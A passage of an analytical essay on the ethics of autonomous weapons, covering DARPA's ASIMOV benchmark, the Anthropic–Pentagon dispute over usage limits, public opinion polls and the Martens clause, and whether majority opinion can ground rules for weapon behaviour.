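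- **Compactness** is how far contractors can cut the number of inputs without losing much performance. Going from 100 inputs to 40 gives a score of 2.5.

The repeatability measure is hard to interpret because DARPA defines it by correct levels, but its worked example counts how many of 50 similar scenarios get the same score. A benchmark that was consistently wrong would score well on the second reading. A small change in a scenario should also sometimes change the score a lot. If a fighter raises his hands, little in the scene has changed, but attacking him may now be a war crime.

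Because the smaller benchmark has to retain only 90% of the first phase's coverage, there is also a risk that contractors will drop an observable that matters in very few scenarios, such as whether someone is surrendering. To prevent this, they would need to keep some observables even if few scenarios depend on them.

### From "governable" to a pass mark

The Pentagon's principle that AI should be governable includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. DARPA's examples list this ability under "reliable" and use "governable" for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences. Anyone turning the principles into tests must therefore first decide which one covers shutdown, because that determines which score drops when a weapon can't be stopped.

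DARPA's list of observables includes the "ability to disengage and deactivate". An invented test of it might use 1,000 generated scenes in which a drone is about to attack a truck. In 100 of them, a bus full of civilians pulls up beside the truck, and the evaluators have decided that the drone should break off. In the other 900, it should continue. Two drones get these results:

| | Breaks off when it should | Breaks off when it should continue |
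|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 95 of 100 | 200 of 900 |
| Drone B | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 |

Drone A makes 15 fewer wrongful attacks but abandons 180 more attacks that the evaluators approved. If only these two kinds of error matter, A is better only if a wrongful attack is more than 12 times as bad as an abandoned one. DARPA thinks evaluators may one day sort ethical decisions into true and false positives and negatives, as engineers already do for technical ones. Evaluators could then count each kind of error, but they would still have to decide how much worse a wrongful attack is than an abandoned one.

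People at the Stanford session wanted to know whether humans would stay in control, but this test measures whether the drone stops itself, so a drone with no radio link could pass it. Evaluators could add a test in which an operator sends an order to stop, but they would then have to decide how quickly the drone must stop and what counts as a pass once a missile is in the air. If they count only orders sent before the missile is launched, they have adopted the board's view that some weapons need not be recallable.

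Finally, the word "unintended" needs someone whose intention counts. In this programme, that is largely the commander.

### The commander's intent and the ethics group

A commander's intent states the purpose of an operation and the result the commander wants, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. DARPA calls adherence to it a key part of ASIMOV, and says that recent programmes performed better when they explicitly included military values. Testing adherence makes sense because a weapon that departs from its commander's intent is dangerous even if its choices are humane.

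However, a system can adhere closely to a commander's intent and still act wrongly if the intent is bad. If a commander wants the truck destroyed "at any cost", a drone that waits for the bus to leave adheres less closely to that intent. The benchmark also includes the laws of war and rules of engagement, which could outweigh the order, but the contractors have to specify that they do. Arkin's ethical governor gave its prohibitions priority by checking them first.

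A separate group advises on ethical, legal and societal implications. Its members comment on how contractors break down the values, judge the generated scenes from a human point of view and review how the tested systems behave. DARPA wants the group to contribute views from "outside military operational values". A government team, not this group, decides whether the benchmarks meet their targets. DARPA also planned ASIMOV without a formal advisory committee like the Defense Innovation Board, which had to announce its public meetings.

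### Two teams and the state of the work

DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. The contractors include Kitware, which also works on In the Moment, and the University of New South Wales, whose researchers ran the Australian survey.

Lockheed Martin's team, which includes Arkin, starts with the weapon and its mission, and scores how far the weapon's conduct goes beyond the legal minimum. CoVar, a smaller AI company, starts with the situation. It set out to represent each scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph (a network of things and the relations between them) and to calculate a score for ethical difficulty from it. For the drone, the graph might link the truck to the apartment block by "is beside" and the commander to the town by "wants to protect".

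In Lockheed Martin's score, the military lawyer makes the main moral judgement by setting the legal minimum, while in CoVar's, whoever draws the graph makes it by deciding what to include. If nobody included the residents, the scene would look easy, however good the mathematics was. But a philosopher and an officer can look at a graph together, and they could notice that the residents are missing.

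The Lockheed Martin team has published its design and a worked example. The programme has two 12-month phases, so contractors who began in late 2024 and continued into the second phase would finish around the end of 2026. On its *ASIMOV* web page, DARPA says the programme will provide a working benchmark "if successful". When the contracts were announced, T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

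### Whose values does the benchmark reward?

A benchmark can show that a weapon conforms to a set of values even if those values are bad. Suppose one army accepts at most one expected civilian death for each rocket launcher it destroys, and another accepts twenty. Both could test their drones with the same software, and each drone would get full marks if it followed its own army's limit. The scores would not show that one drone may kill twenty times as many bystanders as the other.

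DARPA is open to this objection because it defines military operational values descriptively, as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide military personnel during operations. The values of a brutal army would also fit this definition.

The programme partly addresses this. The benchmark must respect the laws of war, so the second army cannot enter any number it likes, although the law gives no figure for what is excessive. Contractors may propose principles beyond the Pentagon's five, and the ethics group can object to their choices. DARPA also intends to make the work public and the tools open to everyone. This is probably the best safeguard, because an outsider could change the limit from twenty to one, run the test again and publish the difference. The safeguard depends on the Pentagon releasing the values and weights it actually uses along with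 the software.

The values chosen for the test will also shape the weapons, because manufacturers will design them to pass. If drone A passes and drone B fails, companies will build more drones like A. The pass mark then works as a value specification, even if no one writes it into a weapon's code.

### When the supplier sets limits

Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon can write their own specifications. Anthropic wanted two limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), Claude could not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. PTI's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes the weapons limit as a proposed contract term that would keep a human in the "kill chain", the sequence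 of decisions before a lethal strike.

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). When Anthropic kept its usage limits, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label is more typical for companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

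Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully blacklist Anthropic. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's actions were unlawful retaliation and violated the First Amendment, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

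Anthropic's weapons limit is like a prohibition in the ethical governor, since no military advantage can outweigh it, but it is much less precise. A human could be in the kill chain by approving every launch, or by approving a list of targets in the morning and taking no further part. An engineer would need to know which kind of approval the limit requires. "Any lawful use" is also a value specification, and it sets the requirement at the legal minimum.

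Both sides have reasonable arguments about who should decide. Anthropic's customers did not elect its managers, and an army can't easily plan around limits that a company might change. A government that answers to voters has a better claim to decide how the country fights. But a company knows a good deal about how its model fails, and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a task where those failures would kill people. Voters also have little chance to judge a use that the government keeps secret.

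A supplier's limit also covers only that supplier's product. A drone might use one company's software to recognise targets and another's to plan attacks. The Pentagon can also replace a company that objects, as it did with Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage. Google declined to renew its Maven contract after its employees protested, and C4ISRNET reported in April 2019 that another company, Anduril, was leading the work.

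## Opinion polls and the "public conscience" in the laws of war

The Pentagon wants AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their products, so the limits on military use would depend largely on the laws of war. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. But the Martens clause, a provision from 1899, refers to the "public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Campaigners for a ban cite opinion polls as evidence that most people object to these weapons on grounds of conscience.

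### The Martens clause and its rival readings

Delegates at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed a declaration to cover this and any other case that the new rules left out. Under it, people would remain protected by principles of international law that come from established custom, the "laws of humanity" and the "requirements of the public conscience". The two Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, repeat the clause in slightly different words.

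On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Customary law consists of the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Britain took this position in the 1990s in a nuclear weapons case before the International Court of Justice, arguing that anyone who thinks a weapon is illegal must still point to a customary rule against it. Under this reading, polls carry almost no legal weight, because custom depends on what states do and accept as law.

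Other lawyers treat the clause as a guide to interpretation, so that when a rule is ambiguous, a court should prefer the meaning that better fits humanity and the public conscience. Proportionality, for instance, depends on the civilian harm that an attacker expects. A court might have to decide whether a commander who launched a weapon six hours before a particular strike can be said to expect anything about it. A strong public conviction that people should make these decisions could tip the court towards the stricter answer. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, Millar and Moon similarly argue that the public conscience should help define "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats often use but find hard to define.

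The widest reading of the Martens Clause treats the public conscience as an independent source of law, so a weapon could be illegal simply because it offends that conscience. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen came close to this view in his dissent in the International Court of Justice's nuclear weapons case. The court confirmed in 1996 that the clause still applies but did not find nuclear weapons illegal in all circumstances.

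The wording gives some support to both sides. The first Protocol, on wars between states, refers to principles of international law "derived from" custom, humanity and the public conscience, which suggests that conscience helps form legal principles rather than replacing them. The second, on civil wars, mentions humanity and the public conscience but not custom.

### The case from polls and the reply to it

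Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, heard both sides at the 2014 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and described them for Good Authority, a political science website. The coalition of campaign groups argued that widespread public concern counts against these weapons under the Martens clause. Opponents of a ban replied that public opinion is fickle, divided and easily manipulated, and that it may rest on self-interest or on fears created by hype. Supporters of the weapons also thought that existing law was sufficient, which would leave no gap for the clause to fill.

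Besides citing polls, the campaigners therefore have to show that the law leaves the question open, that the Martens Clause can make a weapon illegal, and that polls measure the public conscience. A critic can accept that most people dislike autonomous weapons and still dispute any of these three claims.

Polls can matter politically even if the legal argument fails, because governments can ban a weapon by treaty for any reason. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka note in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) that considerations of public conscience have driven negotiations to prohibit other weapons.

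### The polls from 2013 to 2018

In 2013, Carpenter ran one of the first polls on autonomous weapons, surveying 1,000 Americans whom the pollster YouGov matched to the population. She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that 55% opposed the weapons, 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. Nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed. When asked about a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to take a life, 53% supported it. Opposition to autonomous weapons was higher among military personnel and veterans than among the general public, and highest among troops on active duty.

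She also asked people to explain their answers. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Among opponents, three of the four most common themes were humanity, moral conscience and civilians, and very few mentioned a robot uprising. Carpenter concluded that the opposition was deeply moral and did not come from hype. Her contrast between the two sides is probably too sharp, because wanting to save soldiers' lives is also a moral reason, even if the soldiers are one's own.

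The Open Roboethics initiative, a group that studies robot ethics, ran an international online poll in 2015. It asked whether people would support their own country using autonomous weapons over remotely operated ones, and then which kind they would rather be attacked by. Asking both was a good choice because someone who would want autonomous weapons only on their own side is probably not applying a moral rule that covers everyone. However, people chose from lists of reasons for and against the weapons before they answered the general question of whether anyone should develop or use them, so the lists may have influenced their answers. Millar and Moon, who both worked with the initiative, acknowledge this.

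The figure that campaigners could cite most widely came from a 2018 Ipsos poll of 26 countries, which found 61% opposed to autonomous weapons. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, opponents could give several reasons. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report that 66% of them said that letting machines make lethal decisions would "cross a moral line", 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures. Better engineering might satisfy some of those worried about technical failures, but it would not satisfy someone who objected only because the weapons would cross a moral line.

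### What happens when the question changes

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, objected that such polls ask about autonomous weapons "in a vacuum". People might picture the Terminator or dislike weapons in general. In experiments published in 2016, he asked some Americans only whether they supported or opposed developing autonomous weapons, and told others what the weapons would be used for. Opposition was 48% in the first group, but 27% among those told that the weapons would protect US personnel on ships and bases from attack more effectively than the alternatives.

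Carpenter replied that Horowitz had varied only the advantages. None of his versions mentioned a risk to civilians or any of the other drawbacks that campaigners raise. His question was also conditional, so a respondent could approve of a weapon that would protect sailors better than anything else while doubting that such a weapon exists. Her approval would then not show what she thinks of the weapons a navy can buy.

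Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka included a risk to civilians in their survey. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a scenario in which a United Nations force is fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The researchers randomly divided the respondents into five groups. A control group read that either drone might mistake civilians for targets, but was given no figures. The other four groups read how often each drone had made this mistake in previous operations.

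Only 7% of the control group preferred the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as odds ratios, which compare one group's odds with another's. The odds are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not, so the control group's are 7/93, or about 0.075. Multiplying by each ratio in turn gives the approximate percentages:

| Risk of mistaking civilians for targets | Odds ratio against the row above | Preferred the autonomous drone |
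|---|---|---|
| No figures | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.01 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.24 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.24 (not significant) | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy was enough to turn a small minority into a majority. Part of the explanation may be that people who are given no figures assume autonomous drones are less accurate. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

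The 61% did not necessarily want anyone to use an autonomous drone. Respondents could at first answer "neither", but the researchers then made them pick one, and the main analysis uses that forced choice. Someone who opposed the whole attack would reasonably pick the drone less likely to kill villagers.

The fifth group read that both drones were equally risky and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this made no significant difference. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. While 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone and by the other, 41% thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. These respondents seem to have cared more about who would die than about dignity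 and accountability, which diplomats and philosophers often discuss.

The same pattern holds outside the United States. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, though overall support was higher in China.

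### Nine countries and six uses of AI

A poll about "killer robots" combines two things that people might object to, the killing and the automation. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, separated them. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for them, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five countries of the European Union (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The table averages the nine countries' mean ratings:

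| | AI supports decisions | Human in the loop | AI acts autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds supply routes in satellite images: 5.3 | Recommends evacuation routes: 5.2 | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications: 5.1 |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes: 5.1 | Suggests attack options during combat: 4.9 | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention: 4.5 |

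Automation made little difference to ratings of non-lethal uses. It lowered ratings of lethal uses more, mostly at the last step, to an autonomous system. The autonomous lethal system had the lowest mean rating in every country, from 3.9 in the United Kingdom to 5.1 in Taiwan. Only the British mean was below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

The survey design does not perfectly separate killing from automation. Only the description of the last system includes the words "without human intervention". Respondents could imagine a person supervising the communications drones, so the survey may understate how much people dislike non-lethal autonomy.

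Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Mean agreement was 6.0 out of 7 across the nine countries, and at least 5.5 in each. In the United States it was 6.05, yet Americans rated the autonomous lethal system fairly favourably, at 4.31. Many people must have agreed that machines should never make such decisions and then accepted an exception.

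They may have had a good reason, because the survey called the weapon a "defence system" and its targets "enemy units", which some people probably took to mean vehicles or missiles. Others may have agreed with the general statement because it sounds right, without thinking of any particular weapon. A campaigner who quotes the 6.05 and a defence ministry that quotes the 4.31 would both be reporting the survey accurately.

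The ratings probably overstate somewhat how acceptable the weapons are. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. The country averages exclude this group, which people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to be in. The survey also did not cover Ukraine or any other active war zone, where people are most likely to encounter these weapons.

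The strongest predictor of support for the six uses together was a belief that AI benefits society, for example through economic growth. Each extra point on the scale for this belief went with 0.45 more points of support, compared with 0.17 for a more favourable attitude to military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had no clear connection with support for the six uses as a whole, but people one standard deviation more opposed rated the autonomous lethal system 0.17 points lower. People one standard deviation more positive about AI's benefits rated it 0.74 points higher.

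This makes it harder to treat the ratings as a measure of conscience, since a belief that AI will help the economy is not a view about killing. However, the survey can't show that one belief causes the other. Jungherr and colleagues were also surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. They suggest that some respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will. Some people may also tend to choose high numbers.

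Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, support was higher among people who distrusted Russia, and in the United States and the United Kingdom, it was higher among people who trusted the United States.

### Trust and blame

A weapon's autonomy might affect attitudes other than support. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative American sample, varying how much a drone did without its human operator. More autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was, but it reduced both what the researchers call interpersonal trust and the blame people placed on the operator when a mistake killed civilians.

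The result on reliability is hard to reconcile with the answers of the 300 Americans who expected many more mistakes from an autonomous drone. Those respondents estimated the risk for both drones, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

The result on blame fits the Dutch experiments, in which civilians blamed an autonomous drone much more than a human-operated one for the same deaths. Some of the blame seems to move from the person to the machine, which no court can punish. A military that wants to keep its operators accountable could not rely on public anger to help.

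### Framing

Millar and Moon warn that a poll's wording can elicit opinions about something other than the weapon. They imagine a poll that asks people whether their government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People can answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they have a view on terrorism. A question about using drones against terrorist suspects may likewise mostly measure attitudes to terrorists, though the *Washington Post* reported after one such poll in 2012 that the American public "loves drones".

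Millar and Moon also worry that mentioning terrorists or threatened soldiers may make people angry, and psychologists have found that angry people judge wrongdoing more harshly. Calling a robot a guard or protector may also make people think of it as a person. In one experiment, people hesitated longer before crushing a small robot with a mallet if the researcher had told them a story about it. Millar and Moon suspect that the Georgia Tech survey had this problem, since it asked about human soldiers first and autonomous robots last.

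They prefer questions that briefly explain the technology itself without describing a mission. The drawback, as Horowitz had pointed out, is that people who know little about a weapon will supply their own context, quite possibly from a film.

Millar and Moon present these biases as possibilities that still need testing, and the tests so far are fairly reassuring about two of them. Carpenter randomly gave some respondents the words "lethal robots" and "killer robots" and others the more neutral "robotic weapons" and "fully autonomous weapons", but the wording made no difference to the results. Rosendorf and colleagues varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which had no significant effect either.

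Poll results depend on the answers offered and the circumstances described. According to Gallup, 39% of Americans support their country developing autonomous weapons and 48% oppose it, but support rises to 53% if other countries develop them first. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% chose research without deployment, which the poll also offered. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* describes a poll for an advocacy group that asked whether lethal decisions should involve "meaningful human judgment" or be left entirely to AI. In that poll, 75% wanted human judgment, but few people would choose the alternative as worded.

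### Conscience or reaction?

A change of answer does not always show that the first answer was shallow, though critics of the polls often treat it as proof. A woman might oppose autonomous drones because she thinks they will kill more civilians, then change her mind when a researcher tells her that they kill fewer. Her conscience has not changed, because she wanted to protect civilians in both cases. If she had changed her mind because the researcher said "defence system" instead of "killer robot", with no difference in the facts, it would be reasonable to call her answer a reaction to the wording.

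Pollsters measuring public conscience would therefore have to separate people's principles from their beliefs about the facts. They would ask respondents whether using the weapon is wrong rather than whether they oppose it, since people can oppose a weapon because it is expensive or frightening. They would vary the facts, as Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did, and include the drawbacks that Horowitz left out. They would also ask respondents for their reasons, as Carpenter did, and whether their answers would be the same if the enemy had the weapon and they lived where it was used. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether their answers had changed.

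Existing data give a rough idea of how many people want a human to make the decision even if more innocent people die. When the remote-controlled drone was much more likely to hit civilians by mistake, about a third of respondents still chose it. Some of them may not have believed the figures, but the rest presumably held this conviction, which is the kind campaigners attribute to the public as a whole.

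A third of Americans is a much smaller share than 61% of people in 26 countries. The Martens clause does not specify what share of the public would be enough, or which public counts. It was written in 1899, before scientific polling existed, so its drafters can't have had opinion polls in mind. A lawyer could argue that what parliaments, churches and humanitarian organisations have said after long debate is better evidence of the public conscience. Those bodies have at least had to give reasons, but they can be wrong about what the public thinks.

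### What a designer can learn from support for a ban

Even a perfect poll on a ban would address only whether an army may have the weapon. If governments allow it, its designers still need limits on uncertainty and on harm to bystanders. Neither these polls nor the Georgia Tech survey covered those limits. The Australian survey came closer because respondents could choose a drone's features.

As with the anxiety scores in the Dutch experiments, the reasons for people's answers are more useful to a designer than the totals. A fear that the weapons will hit civilians supports a limit on errors, while a belief that a human must decide supports requiring a person to approve each attack.

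The 2022 experiment also suggests that an autonomous drone should have to mistake fewer civilians for targets than a remote-controlled one would on the same mission. A designer could test this standard, and it is more specific than anything in the ban polls. But like Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers, it requires only an improvement on current practice.

Opponents of autonomous weapons also have views on how a permitted weapon should behave, and a researcher who asked only supporters would miss those views. Many opponents would probably want shorter missions, smaller operating areas and stricter rules around homes. But they might refuse to answer if they thought helping to design the weapon would make it look acceptable.

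The DILEMA project's *Public Consultation on Principles and Values for Military AI* (2023) used a short anonymous survey to ask experts and the general public directly which values should guide how armed forces develop and use AI. The project hoped to build a consensus on which public values to protect, but it does not appear to have published the results. Because anyone who came across the survey could answer it, any results would reflect the views of people interested enough to take part, much as in the Georgia Tech survey 16 years earlier.

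## Whether opinion can show what a weapon ought to do

Suppose a well-run survey finds that 80% of people think an autonomous drone should hold fire near occupied homes. A designer might write that rule into the drone's specification because most people judge it right. Other designers reason the same way from the views of a panel of ethicists or officers. Scheutz and Malle asked people online to judge a human and a robot that each had to decide whether to kill some people to save others. They expected the answers to inform "functional, moral, and legal requirements" for robots that can take lives, so that people would find the robots' actions as acceptable as possible.

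"Most officers would fire, so the drone should fire" is an instance of what Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, call the naturalistic fallacy, which is inferring what ought to be only from what is. Their own examples include "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical." Whatever one thinks of honesty, this argument is invalid because it draws a moral conclusion from a premise that makes no moral claim.

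The simplest extra premise that could close the gap is that machines ought to reflect the values researchers observe in people. Kim and colleagues reject it because people often behave badly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it began sending similar messages until Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians behaved better, keeping to the right, but only because its designers had chosen polite pedestrians. Designers who choose whom a machine learns from are already applying a moral standard, which they have to defend.

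Other premises would better connect public opinion to what a weapon ought to do. Opinion might be good evidence of what is right, or the public might be entitled to decide even when it is wrong. Strong public feeling might deserve respect for its own sake. Some philosophers think that opinion, or some improved version of it, makes an act right.

### Large groups as judges of right and wrong

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the best-known argument for trusting large groups in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge independently has a probability *p* of choosing the correct one. The probability that a majority of 101 judges is correct is

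*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, adding up from *k* = 51 to 101

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 101. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. A larger group is therefore an advantage only if its members are better than chance to begin with.

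Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, reply that people who are reliably worse than chance could reverse their judgements once they noticed. That works for a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained. People who are wrong about how many bystanders a drone may kill get no such correction, so they could stay wrong for a long time.

The judges' errors also have to be independent. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which presents a voting system for driverless cars, quotes a hope that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" will cancel out when many people's views are combined. They cancel out only if people make different mistakes. If everyone has seen the same misleading film about drones, or shares a prejudice against the people under them, adding more respondents repeats the mistake.

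Suppose that in 80% of cases the shared evidence is good and each judge has a 60% chance of being right. In the other 20%, the evidence is misleading and the chance falls to 40%. A majority of 101 judges will then be right about 79% of the time. A majority of a million will be right about 80% of the time, because it will almost always be right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups can be more reliable, but that the claim that huge groups are infallible is untenable in almost all real applications.

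Even a modest tendency to follow a leader can make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose judges who are right 60% of the time when they think for themselves sometimes copy a well-known general. When the general is wrong, only judges who don't copy him can vote correctly. The majority of a large group will then be right only if 0.6 × (1 − *f*) is more than 0.5, where *f* is the probability that a judge copies him. This requires each judge to copy the general less than one time in six.

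The theorem is also easier to apply to a yes-or-no question than to a number in a specification. Whether a drone may bomb a funeral is a choice between two options of similar breadth. But if people are asked whether its confidence threshold should be exactly 95%, they are comparing one value with every other, and could easily reject the correct number simply because any particular number seems unlikely to be correct. The philosopher David Estlund raised this problem, though Dietrich and Spiekermann think it matters only when one option is much more specific than the other, as is usually the case with thresholds. Extending the theorem to several options helps a little, because a judge then only has to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one.

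Finally, the question must have a correct answer, a condition Goodin lists when he applies the theorem to democracy. Someone who denies that there are moral truths can't use the theorem to defend a poll about right and wrong, but could still use it for factual questions, such as which of two drones will mistake fewer farmers for fighters.

### The public's right to decide

A court can have the authority to settle a case even when it gets the case wrong. Some people think the public should have similar authority over weapons. Citizens pay for the army, it kills in their name, and they may suffer the retaliation. On this view, they are entitled to set its rules, and an engineer who overrules them because she has a better moral theory is making a decision that is not hers to make. The argument doesn't depend on voters being good judges, or even on there being a moral truth for them to find.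 TNO's proposal that a legislature should write the ethical goal function fits this view well.

This argument gives soldiers and engineers a reason to follow a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. An official can coherently say, "Parliament has decided this, I will carry it out, and I think it's a mistake." If Parliament orders her to massacre prisoners, she should refuse, so its authority has limits that don't come from the vote.

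A survey also lacks the authority of a vote. Respondents don't expect their answers to bind anyone, nobody campaigns against it, and citizens can't vote the researchers out. A parliament could pass a law based on the survey, but the law's authority would come from the parliament.

Counting methods can also leave a minority without any influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes two people choosing how a driverless car should crash. Both want fewer deaths, but one would sacrifice pedestrians before passengers, and the other passengers before pedestrians. Suppose 60 voters give sacrificing pedestrians a weight of +1, and 40 voters, perhaps those who can't afford a car, give it −1. The average weight is +0.2, so the car kills the pedestrians whenever either choice would kill the same number of people, rather than in 60% of those cases.

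### Sparrow's argument from revulsion

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues for taking public feeling into account in a way that doesn't depend on counting votes. He starts from the principle that soldiers owe their enemies respect as human beings, even while trying to kill them. What counts as respect depends partly on convention. For example, mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity, but societies differ over which treatment of a corpse is mutilation. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill as profoundly disrespectful, and that this shared understanding is enough to justify trying to ban such weapons.

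Another philosopher, Richard Dean, grants for the sake of argument that the revulsion is widespread, though he doubts the evidence. People can oppose autonomous weapons because they are pacifists or distrust the software. In the 2020 Ipsos survey, about 40% of all respondents opposed the weapons and said they would cross a moral line. Dean thinks even this shows at most some unease or revulsion.

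Dean's main reply is that respect for conventions gives only a weak reason to act. Suppose an enemy nation believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks its opponents to use copper-free bullets. If other bullets work equally well, Dean thinks the opponents have some reason to agree, even if they consider the belief a superstition. If copper bullets would end the war sooner with much less suffering, that benefit outweighs the reason to agree. A custom against touching strangers with the left hand likewise doesn't matter when someone needs both hands to pull a stranger from a burning car. Dean distinguishes this symbolic respect from the deeper respect for persons that many philosophers consider the basis of morality. Saving lives also expresses the deeper kind, so it will often outweigh the symbolic kind.

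Dean's examples are persuasive, but they don't fully answer Sparrow. Dean mostly treats the duty as owed to people who hold the convention, whereas Sparrow argues that it is owed to the enemy and that the convention only settles what would violate it. The ban on mutilating corpses works this way, and it isn't weak merely because its details are conventional. But that ban rarely leads to deaths. A ban on autonomous drones might lead to more civilian deaths if the drones came to kill fewer civilians than the alternatives, and Sparrow would then have to explain why avoiding an expression of disrespect justifies those extra deaths.

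Sparrow also admits that the revulsion may fade as the weapons become familiar. An army could then remove the objection by ignoring it for long enough, which counts against an argument about what soldiers owe their enemies. The argument is more useful for smaller design choices. If people near a battlefield find it degrading for drones to hover over burials, and the drones can watch the road from elsewhere, even Dean's weak reason is enough to justify a rule against hovering there.

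### When opinion makes an act right

Moral relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to a standard, such as the moral code of a society. If a society's code permits a strike, then the strike is right by that code, and no further fact could show the code to be mistaken. A careful survey of the code would therefore supply what the designer needs. (Augmented utilitarianism, the theory behind TNO's goal function, also scores events relative to whoever is judging them, but it claims only to describe what a society wants.)

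The usual objection to relativism is that it makes moral reformers wrong by definition. The first people to condemn slavery in a slave-holding society contradicted its code, so relativism implies that they were mistaken until they had persuaded enough others. War adds another difficulty because it usually involves at least two societies. A strike can be right by the code of the country that launches it and wrong by the code of the country it hits. A relativist can describe this disagreement accurately but has no neutral way to tell a designer which code to use.

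Constructivists also believe that people make morality instead of discovering it, but they think it comes from a procedure with its own standards. On one version, a rule is right if people would agree to it under fair conditions, such as being well informed and not knowing whether they would be launching the drone or living beneath it. This avoids the problem of the reformer, since a society can fail to live up to what its members would agree to under those conditions. But it also makes ordinary surveys much less relevant. Even if a researcher asks people to imagine living under the drone, their answers are only evidence of what they would accept under fair conditions.

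### Forty million decisions about driverless cars

The largest attempt to collect moral opinions for a machine is the Moral Machine, a website that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched in 2016. Visitors see a driverless car whose brakes have failed and choose who dies, for example three passengers or three pedestrians crossing on a red light. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The clearest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's.

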